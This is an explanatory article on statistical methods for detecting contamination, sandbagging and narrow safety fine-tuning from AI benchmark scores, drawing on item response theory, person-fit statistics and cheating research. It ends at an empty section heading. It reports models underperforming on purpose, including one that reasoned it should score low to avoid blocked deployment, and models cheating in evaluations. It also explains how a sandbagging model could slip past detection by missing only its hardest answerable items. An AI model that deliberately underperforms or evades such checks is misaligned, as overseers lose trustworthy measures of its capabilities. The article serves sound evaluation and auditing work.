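# Detecting targeted training from broken correlations among AI evaluation scores

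## What targeted training is and why one score cannot show it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and outside testers use benchmarks to measure what a language model can do, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, and how it behaves, for instance whether it refuses to help build a weapon. Companies advertise with the results, and the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). Once a score has consequences, people start trying to raise it, and Goodhart's law applies: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

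Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a model's results on several tests can be used to roughly predict its result on another. Targeted training is aimed at the results of particular tests, or at one tested behavior, rather than at the broader ability or disposition the tests are meant to measure. It should change the tested result and leave results on related tests roughly where they were. The question is whether this mismatch can be detected from the scores even when each score looks ordinary on its own.

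### Three cases

Contamination is the simplest case. A benchmark's questions and answers are on a public web page, the page ends up in the training data, and the model later scores well because it has already seen the answers, even though its ability has not improved. Eriksson and colleagues recount a 2023 test in which Narayanan and Kapoor gave OpenAI's GPT-4 programming puzzles from the competition site Codeforces. GPT-4 regularly solved the easy puzzles posted before September 5, 2021, but none of the later ones. Training data can include a benchmark by accident, so "targeted" here describes the effect on the scores better than it describes anyone's motive.

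Sandbagging means performing below one's ability on an evaluation. For example, a model might know the answers to a test of knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, but get half of them wrong. It would then look harmless and go on sale without the safeguards that an accurate score would have triggered.

A developer can train a model to underperform. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built models that underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. To qualify, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task with the password than without it, and the password could not contain any help with the task. Someone can also tell a model to do badly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model followed standing instructions to answer wrongly wherever a right answer might give away dangerous information.

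A model may also reason that it should score low. In another experiment that *Lessons from a Chimp* recounts, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that a score above 50% would block its deployment. The model scored lower than it did without the warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. This is still fairly close to instruction, since the researchers supplied both the goal and the threat. A model might have similar motives without such a prompt. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer from the think tank IAPS, a model that recognizes a test might expect a high score to bring scrutiny, retraining or withdrawal from use. So a broken pattern of scores can be good evidence of sandbagging without being any evidence of targeted training.

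Narrow safety fine-tuning is further training that improves one tested safety behavior without a matching change in related behaviors. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyzes eight safety benchmarks, including AdvBench, which consists of 520 harmful requests and uses a simple text match to decide whether the model refused. Suppose a developer trains a model on those requests, or on paraphrases of them, until it refuses them all with a stock phrase. The model now scores close to perfect on AdvBench, but it may still answer the same request when a user wraps it in a short story or a medical question, because the training didn't include requests in those forms.

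### Why 70% is ambiguous

Suppose three models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first can solve 70 and does. The second can solve only 55% of such questions without having seen them, but a third of the test was in its training data, so it gets about 33 right from memory and solves about 37 of the other 67. The third can solve 90 but deliberately misses 20 of them. A longer test with the same mix of questions would not distinguish the three models, because it would only narrow the margin of error around 70%.

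Cheating can also inflate a score without any targeted training. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model that cheats can appear to complete a difficult task when it has really exploited the task or its environment.

Comparing GPT-4's results on two sets of Codeforces puzzles that should have been about equally hard for it exposed the problem. The methods in this field generalize this comparison by checking whether a model's score is consistent with its other results that the suspected fault should not have affected.

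### Reading a row of scores

The data form a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. A model's row is its score profile. The numbers below are invented and much tidier than real ones.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50 | 40 | 45 | 35 | 42.5 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 55 | 45 | 52.5 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 65 | 55 | 62.5 |
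| D | 50 | 60 | 45 | 35 | 47.5 |

Model D is unusual only in its combination of scores. Its average falls between those of A and B, and each of its four scores also appears in another model's row of the table.

Correlation measures how closely two columns rise and fall together. It runs from −1, where one column falls in exact proportion as the other rises, through 0, where there is no such relation, to 1, where one rises in exact proportion to the other. Among Models A, B and C, every pair of columns has a correlation of 1. Each model is 10 points better than the one before it at everything, so its whole row can be rebuilt from a single number, its overall level. The general factor is this single dimension along which most scores rise and fall together. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) computes it from real data as the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures more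 of the differences between models than any other such sum. Krakauer separates this statistical regularity from the further claim that a single capacity inside the models causes it, and looking for odd profiles requires only the regularity.

The residual is the observed score minus the score predicted from the model's other results. Model D matches Model A in knowledge, coding and science, and A scored 40 in mathematics, so D's predicted mathematics score is also 40. D actually scored 60, which gives a residual of +20. Including D also breaks the correlation between knowledge and mathematics, lowering it from 1 to 0.45. This is another reason to estimate the expected relation only from reference models, which are presumed ordinary, and to exclude the model under suspicion.

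The most obvious explanation for D's scores is that somebody trained it on the mathematics test. D's mathematics score is also exactly the same as C's, so D could be as able as C and holding back 20 points on each of the other three benchmarks. D could also be a legitimate mathematics specialist. The residual shows that the row needs an explanation, but choosing among these three takes other evidence.

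### Items, topics and whole benchmarks

An auditor can look for this kind of mismatch at three levels of detail.

The finest level is the single item, one question within a benchmark. If many models have taken the test, the auditor knows which items are easy and which are hard. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that a model that fails easy items and passes hard ones has an improbable pattern of answers, even if its overall pass rate looks normal. Checking for this pattern requires the model's answer to each question, which developers seldom publish. It also requires a sound answer key, because failing an item whose official answer is wrong is not suspicious. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same family of statistics to the benchmarks themselves and finds such items. One question is why brown rice cannot speak correct English. The answer marked as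 correct relies on an invented slang meaning for "brown rice", and the answer marked as wrong is that the question makes no sense.

At the level of topics, the auditor compares parts of a larger suite, such as virology with the rest of biology, or requests about weapons with requests about fraud. This is the natural way to look for a model that hides one dangerous specialty. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a safety version of the problem by instructing models to be as cautious as possible in only their weakest category of harm. They also call this sandbagging, although the models feign caution rather than weakness.

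Whole benchmarks are the coarsest level of comparison and the most accessible, because they require only published scores. The expected correlation between scores at this level can be negative. In the same safety data, models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones is therefore unusual, but this doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong with it.

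Memorization can be detectable only by comparing scores across benchmarks, or only by looking at individual items within one benchmark. A model that has memorized an entire benchmark passes nearly every item, easy and hard alike, so its answers within that benchmark look regular, and the memorization shows only in comparison with its scores on other benchmarks. If a model has memorized just a handful of very hard items, its total score barely changes, and the memorization shows only in the pattern of items it passes and fails.

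### Where the idea comes from

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared how boys at one preparatory school ranked in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and the ability to tell two tones apart. All fifteen correlations between pairs of these measures were positive, from 0.40 between music and tone discrimination to 0.83 between classics and French. He attributed this pattern to a common function that every branch of intellectual activity draws on. Psychologists have disputed his explanation ever since, though they have largely accepted the correlations.

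In two footnotes, Spearman discussed cases that seemed not to fit his rule. The best musician in the school was far from the top in his studies, but Spearman saw no conflict, because a correlation "proclaims" deviations rather than excluding them, and even gives their probability. He also knew of data from Columbia University in which the pattern was weaker. He explained that university students specialize, each putting effort into the subjects that serve a chosen purpose. AI models built for one kind of work can weaken the correlations among evaluation scores in the same way.

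Statisticians had long looked for copying by searching for improbable agreement between two students' answer sheets. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) applied the idea to teachers who alter their pupils' answers. Using question-by-question records from the Chicago public schools, they looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and for unusual answer patterns, such as identical blocks across a class. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms a year.

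Chicago then let Jacob and Levitt check their method, and *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002) reports the results. A few weeks after the original exam, the school system retested 117 classrooms with a different version of the test and its own staff in charge. Classes with both large gains and suspicious answers lost 16.2 points in reading, on a test where a typical pupil gains about 15 points in a year. Classes with large gains and ordinary answers rose slightly. Classes with suspicious answers but no unusual gain lost 8.8 points. This last group is the most relevant here because nothing in its total scores would have attracted attention. The differences in mathematics were smaller but in the same direction. Of the four answer patterns in the screen, getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong predicted the losses much better than the other three.

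This is about as good a validation as such a screen can get, but the screen had limits. Odd patterns also arise by chance, and the screen missed much of the moderate cheating that Jacob and Levitt planted in their own data. Their remedy, a guarded retest, carries over to only some of the AI cases. With new questions, a retest exposes memorized answers, but it does little against a model that is holding back, because the model can hold back again.

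Clinical psychology has more experience with deliberate low scores. A patient who claims compensation for a brain injury has a reason to do badly on a memory test. *Differentiating Factitious from Malingered Symptomatology* cites a survey in which the vast majority of North American neuropsychologists regarded checks for feigning as mandatory in forensic work. One classic sign of feigning is a score below what blind guessing would give, but *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) notes that this check misses many feigners because they answer at random. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) applies the method to language models and warns that, while such a score strongly suggests that a person knows the right answers, in a model it could also come from quirks in how the model handles the answer options.

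### The two assumptions

This approach assumes that ordinary models have regular profiles, so reference models can usefully predict the next model's scores. It also assumes that targeted training disturbs the profile by changing some scores without matching changes in related ones. Jacob and Levitt made similar assumptions in their study of classroom cheating. They assumed that the cheating classes would have looked like the others if no one had cheated, and that cheating makes odd results more likely.

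Either assumption can fail. An honest specialist violates the first. The second fails when the fault lowers every score equally. For example, subtracting 10 points from each of Model C's scores in the table gives Model B's scores, which look ordinary.

The first assumption is also less likely to hold for AI models than for schoolchildren. Krakauer notes that models are not independent draws from a natural population. Each release is meant to improve on earlier ones, the models learn from overlapping collections of text, and laboratories optimize against benchmarks they know. If laboratories have trained most of the reference models for the same benchmark, those models' inflated scores define what is normal, and a model that was never trained on the questions will have the large residual.

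## The statistics of an unusual score profile

A profile is unusual if ordinary models would seldom produce it, so an auditor first needs a description of how ordinary models answer. For single items, that description usually comes from item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams and questionnaires. IRT treats each answer as random, with probabilities that depend on both the test-taker and the question. For whole benchmarks, the description consists of the averages and correlations of the scores.

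### From ability to a chance of passing

Most benchmark scores are plain averages, which count every question as equally informative, as Jo and Wilson (2025) point out in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*. IRT gives each item a curve of its own. In the two-parameter version, the chance of passing is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, P is one half. If a is 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance of passing, and a model one unit below has a 27% chance.

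Discrimination sets how steep the curve is. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an item with a discrimination of about 2.45. A model whose ability is half a unit below that item's difficulty has a 23% chance of passing, and a model half a unit above it has a 77% chance. With a discrimination of 0.5, those chances would be 44% and 56%.

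If every item has the same discrimination, the formula reduces to the Rasch model, the simplest member of the family. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the Rasch model on their eight safety benchmarks and rejected it on all of them. The fitted discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark.

The auditor observes only a grid of passes and fails, and estimates θ, a and b by finding the values that make that grid most probable. The units are arbitrary, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged. Analysts therefore usually fix the scale by giving the abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

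Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination by marginal maximum likelihood. This method averages the probability of each model's answers over all possible abilities, and finds the item values that make these averaged probabilities as high as possible across all the models. The team then used those values to find the most probable ability θ for each model, given its answers and a prior assumption that abilities are normally distributed. *Stress-Testing* instead estimates items and abilities together, with priors on both.

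Without the prior, the best estimate of θ solves a short equation, in which x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

Σ a(x − P) = 0, summed over the items.

The ability estimate, θ, is the value at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number, with each item weighted by its discrimination. In the Rasch model the weights are equal, so two AI models with the same total get the same θ regardless of which items they passed. The estimate therefore can't reveal an odd pattern of answers, and the auditor needs a separate statistic to detect one.

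Some items also measure ability much more precisely than others. An item contributes information of a²P(1 − P), which is largest when the model has an even chance of passing. With a hundred items that each have a discrimination of 1, the standard error on θ is 0.2 if the model has an even chance of passing each item, and 0.46 if it has a 95% chance. A strong model's ability is therefore hard to measure precisely on an easy benchmark, even a long one.

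### Guessing and ceilings

In the two-parameter formula a very weak model has almost no chance of passing and a very strong one almost no chance of failing. Neither is quite true of real benchmarks. On a question with four options, blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. The three-parameter version adds a floor, c:

P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes c as the chance that a minimally capable model answers correctly, by luck or by some other means that requires no knowledge. A four-parameter version adds a ceiling, d, to allow for mistakes by able test-takers, and replaces (1 − c) with (d − c).

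Adding a floor or ceiling to the two-parameter curve can decide whether a pattern looks suspicious. Suppose the curve gives a model a 10% chance of passing a hard four-option item. A floor of 25% raises that chance to 32.5%, so a pass is no longer very surprising. Now suppose the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance of passing an easy item whose official answer is wrong. A ceiling of 97% raises the chance of failure from one in a thousand to about one in thirty.

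More parameters are also harder to estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the versions using AIC, a measure that rewards fit and penalizes each extra parameter. The floor improved AIC on only one of the eight benchmarks, HarmBench, possibly because a lenient judge sometimes credits a refusal that did not occur, and the ceiling improved it on none. On several benchmarks the four-parameter model fit worse than the three-parameter model. Since the larger family contains the smaller one, this means the computer's search failed to find the best values. The floor has a clearer purpose for capability tests with four answer options than for refusals, so this comparison doesn't settle which version to use for those tests.

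### Too few models for the number of items

Human exams often have thousands of test-takers and perhaps a hundred questions, whereas AI benchmarks have more items than models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 192 models and, after cleaning, 5,067 items, each of which needs a difficulty and a discrimination parameter.

If every model above a certain ability passes an item and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits the results better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. Similarly, the estimated difficulty of an item that nearly every model passes drifts toward minus infinity. Perfect splits happen by chance much more often with 50 models than with 5,000.

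These errors then distort judgments of individual models. If an item's discrimination is really 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty fails it 27% of the time. If the discrimination is estimated as 5, the same failure appears to have a 0.7% chance, so an ordinary miss looks like evidence of sandbagging.

Priors limit these extreme values. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put one on discrimination and one on the item's intercept (minus a times b, which carries the difficulty), so that an extreme estimate needs strong support from the data. To test the effect, they randomly split the models into two halves, fitted the items separately in each, and measured how much of the discrimination of the first half's 25 most discriminating items remained in the second. On AdvBench, 28% remained without priors and 68% with them. On HarmBench, the figures were 38% and 76%. Even with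 priors, then, these items lost roughly a quarter to a third of their estimated discrimination on new models. The priors changed most items' values little and mainly moderated the extreme ones.

### Scoring the pattern of answers

The usual person-fit statistic, l_z, compares the probability of a model's answers with the typical probability of answers from a model of the same ability. For example, a model's chances of passing six items might be fixed at .95, .90, .80, .50, .30 and .10. The model can score four out of six in a regular pattern, by passing the four easiest items and failing the other two, or in a reversed pattern, by failing the two easiest and passing the other four.

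The calculation starts with the probability of the whole pattern. If the answers are independent once ability is known, this is a product that takes P for each pass and 1 − P for each fail. The regular pattern has a probability of .95 × .90 × .80 × .50 × .70 × .90, or about .22. The reversed pattern has a probability of .05 × .10 × .80 × .50 × .30 × .10, or .00006, which makes it about 3,600 times rarer. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the log-likelihood:

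l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)].

It is −1.53 for the regular pattern and −9.72 for the reversed one.

These values mean little by themselves, because every additional item lowers l, even for an honest test-taker. The next step is therefore to subtract the value expected from a model with these chances:

E(l) = Σ [P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P)] = −2.65.

The last step is to divide by the standard deviation, so that the result has the same scale on any test. The variance of l is

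Var(l) = Σ P(1 − P)[ln(P / (1 − P))]² = 1.74,

and its square root is 1.32. This gives

l_z = (l − E(l)) / √Var(l).

For the regular pattern, l_z is (−1.53 + 2.65) / 1.32, or about +0.85. For the reversed pattern, it is (−9.72 + 2.65) / 1.32, or about −5.4, a strongly negative value, which indicates an improbable pattern.

Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, writes the numerator as a sum over items of (x − P) ln(P / (1 − P)), which shows where the difference comes from.

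| Chance of passing | .95 | .90 | .80 | .50 | .30 | .10 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular pattern | +0.15 | +0.22 | +0.28 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.22 | +1.12 |
| Reversed pattern | −2.80 | −1.98 | +0.28 | 0 | −0.59 | −1.98 | −7.07 |

The item with an even chance contributes nothing, since neither answer is surprising. Failing the 90% item lowers l_z as much as passing the 10% item. A model that has memorized a few very hard questions and a model that deliberately misses easy ones can therefore get the same l_z, and the auditor has to look at the items to tell them apart.

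The sum also depends on the answers being independent given ability, which statisticians call local independence. *Stress-Testing* lists common violations, such as items that paraphrase one another, share a passage or reward the same narrow trick. These violations can occur even when the model has no memory of other questions. If a benchmark contains ten rewordings of one easy question and a model misunderstands it, the same mistake enters the sum ten times.

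### Where to put the cutoff

If l_z followed the standard normal curve, an auditor could read the false-positive rate from a table, with 10% of ordinary test-takers falling below −1.28 and 1% below −2.33. But the normal curve fits the six-item test badly at both ends. No pattern on that test can score above +0.85, while a normal curve would put a fifth of test-takers there. It would also put fewer than one in ten million below −5.3, yet the reversed pattern alone has a chance of 6 in 100,000.

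Longer tests reduce that problem, but another remains at any length. The example used fixed chances of passing, as if the model's ability were known. In practice the auditor estimates ability from the same answers being checked, and the estimate shifts to fit them. This makes the answers look less unusual than they would if the true ability were used. As a result, l_z varies less than the normal curve predicts, and an auditor who relies on the normal table will miss cases.

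The statistician Tom Snijders worked out a correction in 2001. Sinharay derives it by a more direct route and shows that it amounts to subtracting a term from the variance. With w for ln(P / (1 − P)), P′ for the slope of the item's curve at the estimated ability and I for the total information, the corrected variance is

Σ w²P(1 − P) − (Σ P′w)² / I.

The first sum is the variance used in the example. The second part is never negative, so the correction either reduces the variance, which moves l_z further from zero, or leaves it unchanged.

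How much the correction matters depends on the mix of items. If the six items discriminate equally, it only lowers the variance from 1.74 to 1.70, because w is positive for easy items and negative for hard ones, and the two nearly cancel. The correction matters much more when every item is fairly easy for the model, as when strong models take old benchmarks. If the chances of a correct answer are .95, .90, .80, .80, .70 and .60, the variance falls from 1.65 to 0.42, and the uncorrected l_z is only about half as large as it should be. Snijders also found in simulations that the correction grew as ability rose.

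The corrected statistic is exact only for infinitely long tests. Sinharay simulated 1,000 groups of 1,000 honest test-takers at each of several test lengths, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. On a 12-item test, a widely used software package flagged 1.6% of the test-takers when it estimated ability by weighted likelihood. The rate was 1.2% without the package's adjustment to the mean, which Sinharay shows to be unnecessary. Unlike real test-takers, however, the simulated ones followed the IRT formula perfectly.

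Language models in particular differ in which items they do well on. A formula with a single ability score requires a more able model to have a better chance of passing every item. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) relaxes this by placing models and items on a map, where a model is more likely to pass the items closer to it. A model that specializes in coding might be close to the programming questions and far from the history questions. Its answers would look improbable under the one-ability formula even without any tampering.

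For these reasons, many auditors set the cutoff from observed scores instead of the normal table. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues computed l_z for 171 models on 196 HarmBench items and put the cutoff at the 10th percentile, −0.87, which flagged most of the models told to feign caution selectively. A normal distribution would put 19% of ordinary models below −0.87, not 10%, so the observed distribution clearly wasn't normal. An empirical cutoff accounts for short tests, estimated abilities and ordinary specialization. It holds for a new model only if that model resembles the ones used to set it, and a 10% false-positive rate can still leave most alarms false when real cases are rare.

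### Whole benchmarks

When only benchmark totals are available, the simplest approach is to predict one score from another. Each score is first standardized by subtracting the reference models' mean and dividing by their standard deviation, so +1.5 means 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If two benchmarks have correlation ρ and a model's standardized scores on them are z₁ and z₂, the best linear prediction of z₂ is ρz₁. The residual, z₂ − ρz₁, has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²) among ordinary models. With several other benchmarks, the prediction comes from a regression on all of them.

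The Mahalanobis distance extends this to a whole profile without singling out one benchmark as the suspect. Let x be the column of a model's scores, m the column of reference means and S the matrix of variances and covariances among the benchmarks. Then

D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m).

This is a squared distance from the average that counts deviations in rare directions more heavily than deviations in common ones. For two standardized scores it becomes

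D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, the chance that an ordinary model gets a D² at least this large is e^(−D²/2) for two benchmarks. For more benchmarks, it comes from the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per benchmark.

Suppose a model scores +1.5 standard deviations from the mean on one benchmark and −1.0 on another. Neither score is unusual alone, since about 13% of ordinary models are at least 1.5 standard deviations from the mean in either direction and about 32% are at least 1.0 away. The first two rows below differ only in the correlation between the benchmarks. In the third row, the model is equally weak on both.

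| Two scores | Correlation | Predicted second score | Residual, in its standard deviations | D² | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1.5, −1.0 | 0.9 | +1.35 | −5.4 | 31 | about 10⁻⁷ |
| +1.5, −1.0 | 0.5 | +0.75 | −2.0 | 6.3 | about .04 |
| −1.5, −1.5 | 0.9 | −1.35 | −0.3 | 2.4 | about .3 |

The same pair of scores is nearly impossible if the correlation between the two evaluations is 0.9, but only mildly unusual if it is 0.5. The method therefore works well only when ordinary models' scores on the two evaluations are strongly correlated.

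In the third row, D² is 2.4, and 2.25 of that is the square of the first score, so the mismatch between the two scores contributes almost nothing. If this model could really score +1.5 on both benchmarks and were sandbagging by three standard deviations on each, its D² would be 2.4 with or without the sandbagging. A uniform loss, like the drop that turned Model C's scores into Model B's, only moves a model along the line on which ordinary models already lie.

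The very small p-value in the first row also needs caution, because it was calculated as if the means and the correlation were known exactly. If the auditor estimated them from 20 reference models, the appropriate distribution for the same D² has a much heavier tail, and p rises from about 10⁻⁷ to about .0002. The profile is still suspicious, but much less so. The calculation is impossible if there are at least as many benchmarks as reference models, because S then has no inverse.

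Some residuals are real but don't come from training on the test. Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks, comparing scores on the original wording with scores on many rewordings of the same questions. In 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, the original wording gave a systematically different score, by up to 15 percentage points. The direction varied from model to model, so the effect doesn't cancel when an auditor compares one model with others. It can look just like a small amount of contamination, and adding more questions in the same style won't remove it.

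The reference group can be faulty too. *A novel CFA+EFA model to detect aberrant respondents* (Cao, Finos and colleagues, 2023) reviews how bad answers distort correlations in questionnaires. People who answer at random weaken the correlations, while people who tick the same box throughout strengthen them. Job applicants who fake good answers also strengthen correlations, because they tend to give the same ideal answers, and this can make several distinct traits look like one. Correlations among AI benchmarks could be inflated in a similar way if many developers train for the same group of tests. The paper's model fits one correlation structure to honest respondents and another to aberrant ones at the same time, and calculates each person's probability of belonging to either group. It doesn't assume a clean reference group, but the analyst must specify in advance what honest answers look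 like.

### Finding cheaters and leaked items together

A general statistic like l_z is useful when the auditor doesn't know what kind of irregularity to expect. Sinharay notes that a test aimed at one specific irregularity can be more powerful. For example, an auditor who knows which benchmark questions have leaked can estimate a model's ability separately on those questions and on the rest, and compare the two estimates. Often this comparison isn't possible because nobody knows which questions leaked.

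Chen, Lu and Moustaki (2019), in *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection*, look for the cheaters and the leaked items simultaneously. They begin with the Rasch model, in which the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer is θ − b, and add one term:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b + C × L × δ.

C is 1 if the test-taker had advance knowledge and 0 otherwise. L is 1 if the item had leaked and 0 otherwise. The advantage δ applies only when a cheater answers a leaked item. Neither C nor L is known, so the method estimates C for each person and L for each item from the grid of answers. It can do this because cheaters do better than their ability predicts on the same group of leaked items, so identifying either group helps identify the other. A single lucky test-taker or a single unusually easy question doesn't produce this pattern.

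Chen and colleagues tried this on a professional licensing exam with 170 questions and 1,624 test-takers. The testing program had already identified 41 people as likely cheaters and 64 questions as compromised, partly through outside investigation. The researchers used these labels only to check their results. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen labeled cheater ranks above a randomly chosen other test-taker, so 50% is no better than guessing. Ranking people by total score achieved 55%. The joint method achieved 87% for test-takers and 84% for questions. People with advance knowledge tend to answer faster, and adding response times to the analysis raised these figures to 89% and 87%.

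The advantage on any one question was modest. The estimated δ of about 0.9 raises a test-taker's chance of answering correctly from 50% to 71%. The advantage was detectable only because it recurred across dozens of questions. The method estimated that 2.8% of test-takers were cheaters and 40% of questions had leaked, close to the program's own figures of 2.5% and 38%. The program's labels may contain mistakes, so its figures may not be exact either.

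The method estimates each person's probability of cheating. Chen and colleagues build a list from these estimates, starting with the most probable cheater and adding names until the average probability of innocence, which is the expected share of innocent people on the list, reaches a chosen limit. A limit of 1% gave 25 names, 5% gave 46 and 10% gave 61. These percentages hold only if the formula is right. The method treats any departure from the Rasch model as advance knowledge, including a second skill that some people have and others lack. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend the list as a first screen for further investigation.

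Benchmarks have the same structure, with models as the test-takers, but the method works less well on them because there are far fewer models than examinees and contamination may be far more common than 2.8%. If every model has seen the leaked items, C is 1 for all of them, and the advantage δ can't be distinguished from a lower difficulty b. The method therefore needs a good number of models that haven't seen the questions.

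### Scores below chance

Unlike the methods so far, the below-chance test needs no reference group of other models, because it compares a model's score with blind guessing. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who claimed an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed the man two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The man chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Someone who couldn't tell would be wrong about half the time, so the probability of ten wrong answers in a row would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. To be wrong so consistently, the man had to know which set was worth more.

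The general version uses the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible score when every answer is a guess. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* applies it to hearing tests. It sets an upper limit, above which a patient must be hearing something, and a lower limit, below which the score is too low to come from guessing. On 50 questions with two options each, guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, and 18 or fewer about 3% of the time.

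A score can be significantly below chance only if the test has enough questions, and the number needed rises with the number of answer options. With two options, five wrong answers out of five are significant at the 5% level. With ten options, a guesser is usually wrong, so even a score of zero isn't significant until the test has at least 29 questions. Ten options also leave more room for the quirks that Cacioli warns of, such as favoring one letter. In that study, models told to underperform didn't fall below chance in any of the twelve combinations of model and subject.

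*A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) calls below-chance scores the best determinant of malingering, but they are uncommon. According to Orthey and colleagues, testing for them catches 40% to 60% of people who feign in laboratory studies and passes about 95% of genuine performers. Most of the feigners it misses deliberately answer at random because they expect a check for too many wrong answers. About 45% to 50% of participants do this.

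Clinicians have tried to catch more feigners in several ways. *Determination of the smoking gun of intent* (Binder and Chafetz, 2017) argues for a significance level of .20 instead of .05. On the 50-question test, this would raise the limit from 18 correct to 21, and about 16% of people who were guessing would score 21 or lower. Another way is to use a task that looks hard but is easy. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes the Test of Memory Malingering, which shows a person 50 line drawings and then asks which drawing in each of 50 pairs was in the set. People with real memory problems do well on it, so a score of 45 or less on the later trials is grounds for suspicion, even though 45 is far above chance.

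A third approach compares performance across levels of item difficulty. Orthey and colleagues describe a study by Frederick and Foster in which genuine test-takers did steadily worse as the items got harder. Feigners did worse than chance on the easy items and rose toward chance on the hard ones, presumably because they could avoid a right answer only when they knew it. Pooling all the items would dilute this signal, but l_z is sensitive to it because failures on easy items lower it most.

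A sandbagging model can get past both tests by missing the hardest questions it can answer. Suppose it can answer 90 of 100 four-option questions but deliberately scores 50. That is well above the 25 or so expected from guessing. Choosing the 40 questions to miss at random would lower its l_z, because many of them would be easy, but if it misses the 40 hardest it can answer, its passes and fails will look like those of an honest model with less ability.

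## How closely the capability scores of ordinary models move together

A mismatch between two scores is strong evidence of targeted training only if ordinary models' scores on those benchmarks are closely correlated. Most measured correlations between capability benchmarks are between 0.5 and 0.9. They depend heavily on which models and benchmarks are included, so an auditor can't simply reuse a published figure.

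### A few numbers in place of many

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyzed the scores of 77 open models on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability, with fewer than 1% of the scores missing. It used principal component analysis, in which the first component is the weighted sum that serves as the general factor, and each later component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variance while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together for about 97%. These were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, but a set of instruction-tuned models gave similar results.

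The purpose was prediction. An ordinary scaling law predicts a model's performance from its training compute, the amount of calculation that went into training it. Such a law works within one family of models but not across families, because some get more ability out of the same compute. Ruan and colleagues put an extra step in between:

S ≈ θ log C + ν, and σ⁻¹(E) ≈ β · S + α.

Here C is compute, S is the model's short list of component scores, and E is its error rate on some other task. Each family has its own θ and ν, but β and α are the same for every model. Two models with the same S should therefore do equally well on the other task, however they were trained. The team called these relations observational scaling laws because they come from observing existing models, without training new ones. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, the team accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would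 perform as an agent on tasks that take several steps. A search for suspicious residuals also assumes that models with the same S should get the same score.

The research group Epoch AI has published more recent figures, based on how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order. Across 15 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A coding test therefore predicts a model's mathematics score almost as well as another mathematics test does.

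A figure of 0.73 is modest for detection. If it is treated as an ordinary correlation, predicting one benchmark from another leaves a residual whose standard deviation is 68% of the benchmark's own. Adding more benchmarks helps only up to a point. If every pair had a correlation of 0.73 and shared only a single general factor, ten other benchmarks would reduce the residual to 54%. An unlimited number would reduce it only to 52%, because the remaining variation would be specific to the benchmark being predicted.

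### The Epoch Capabilities Index

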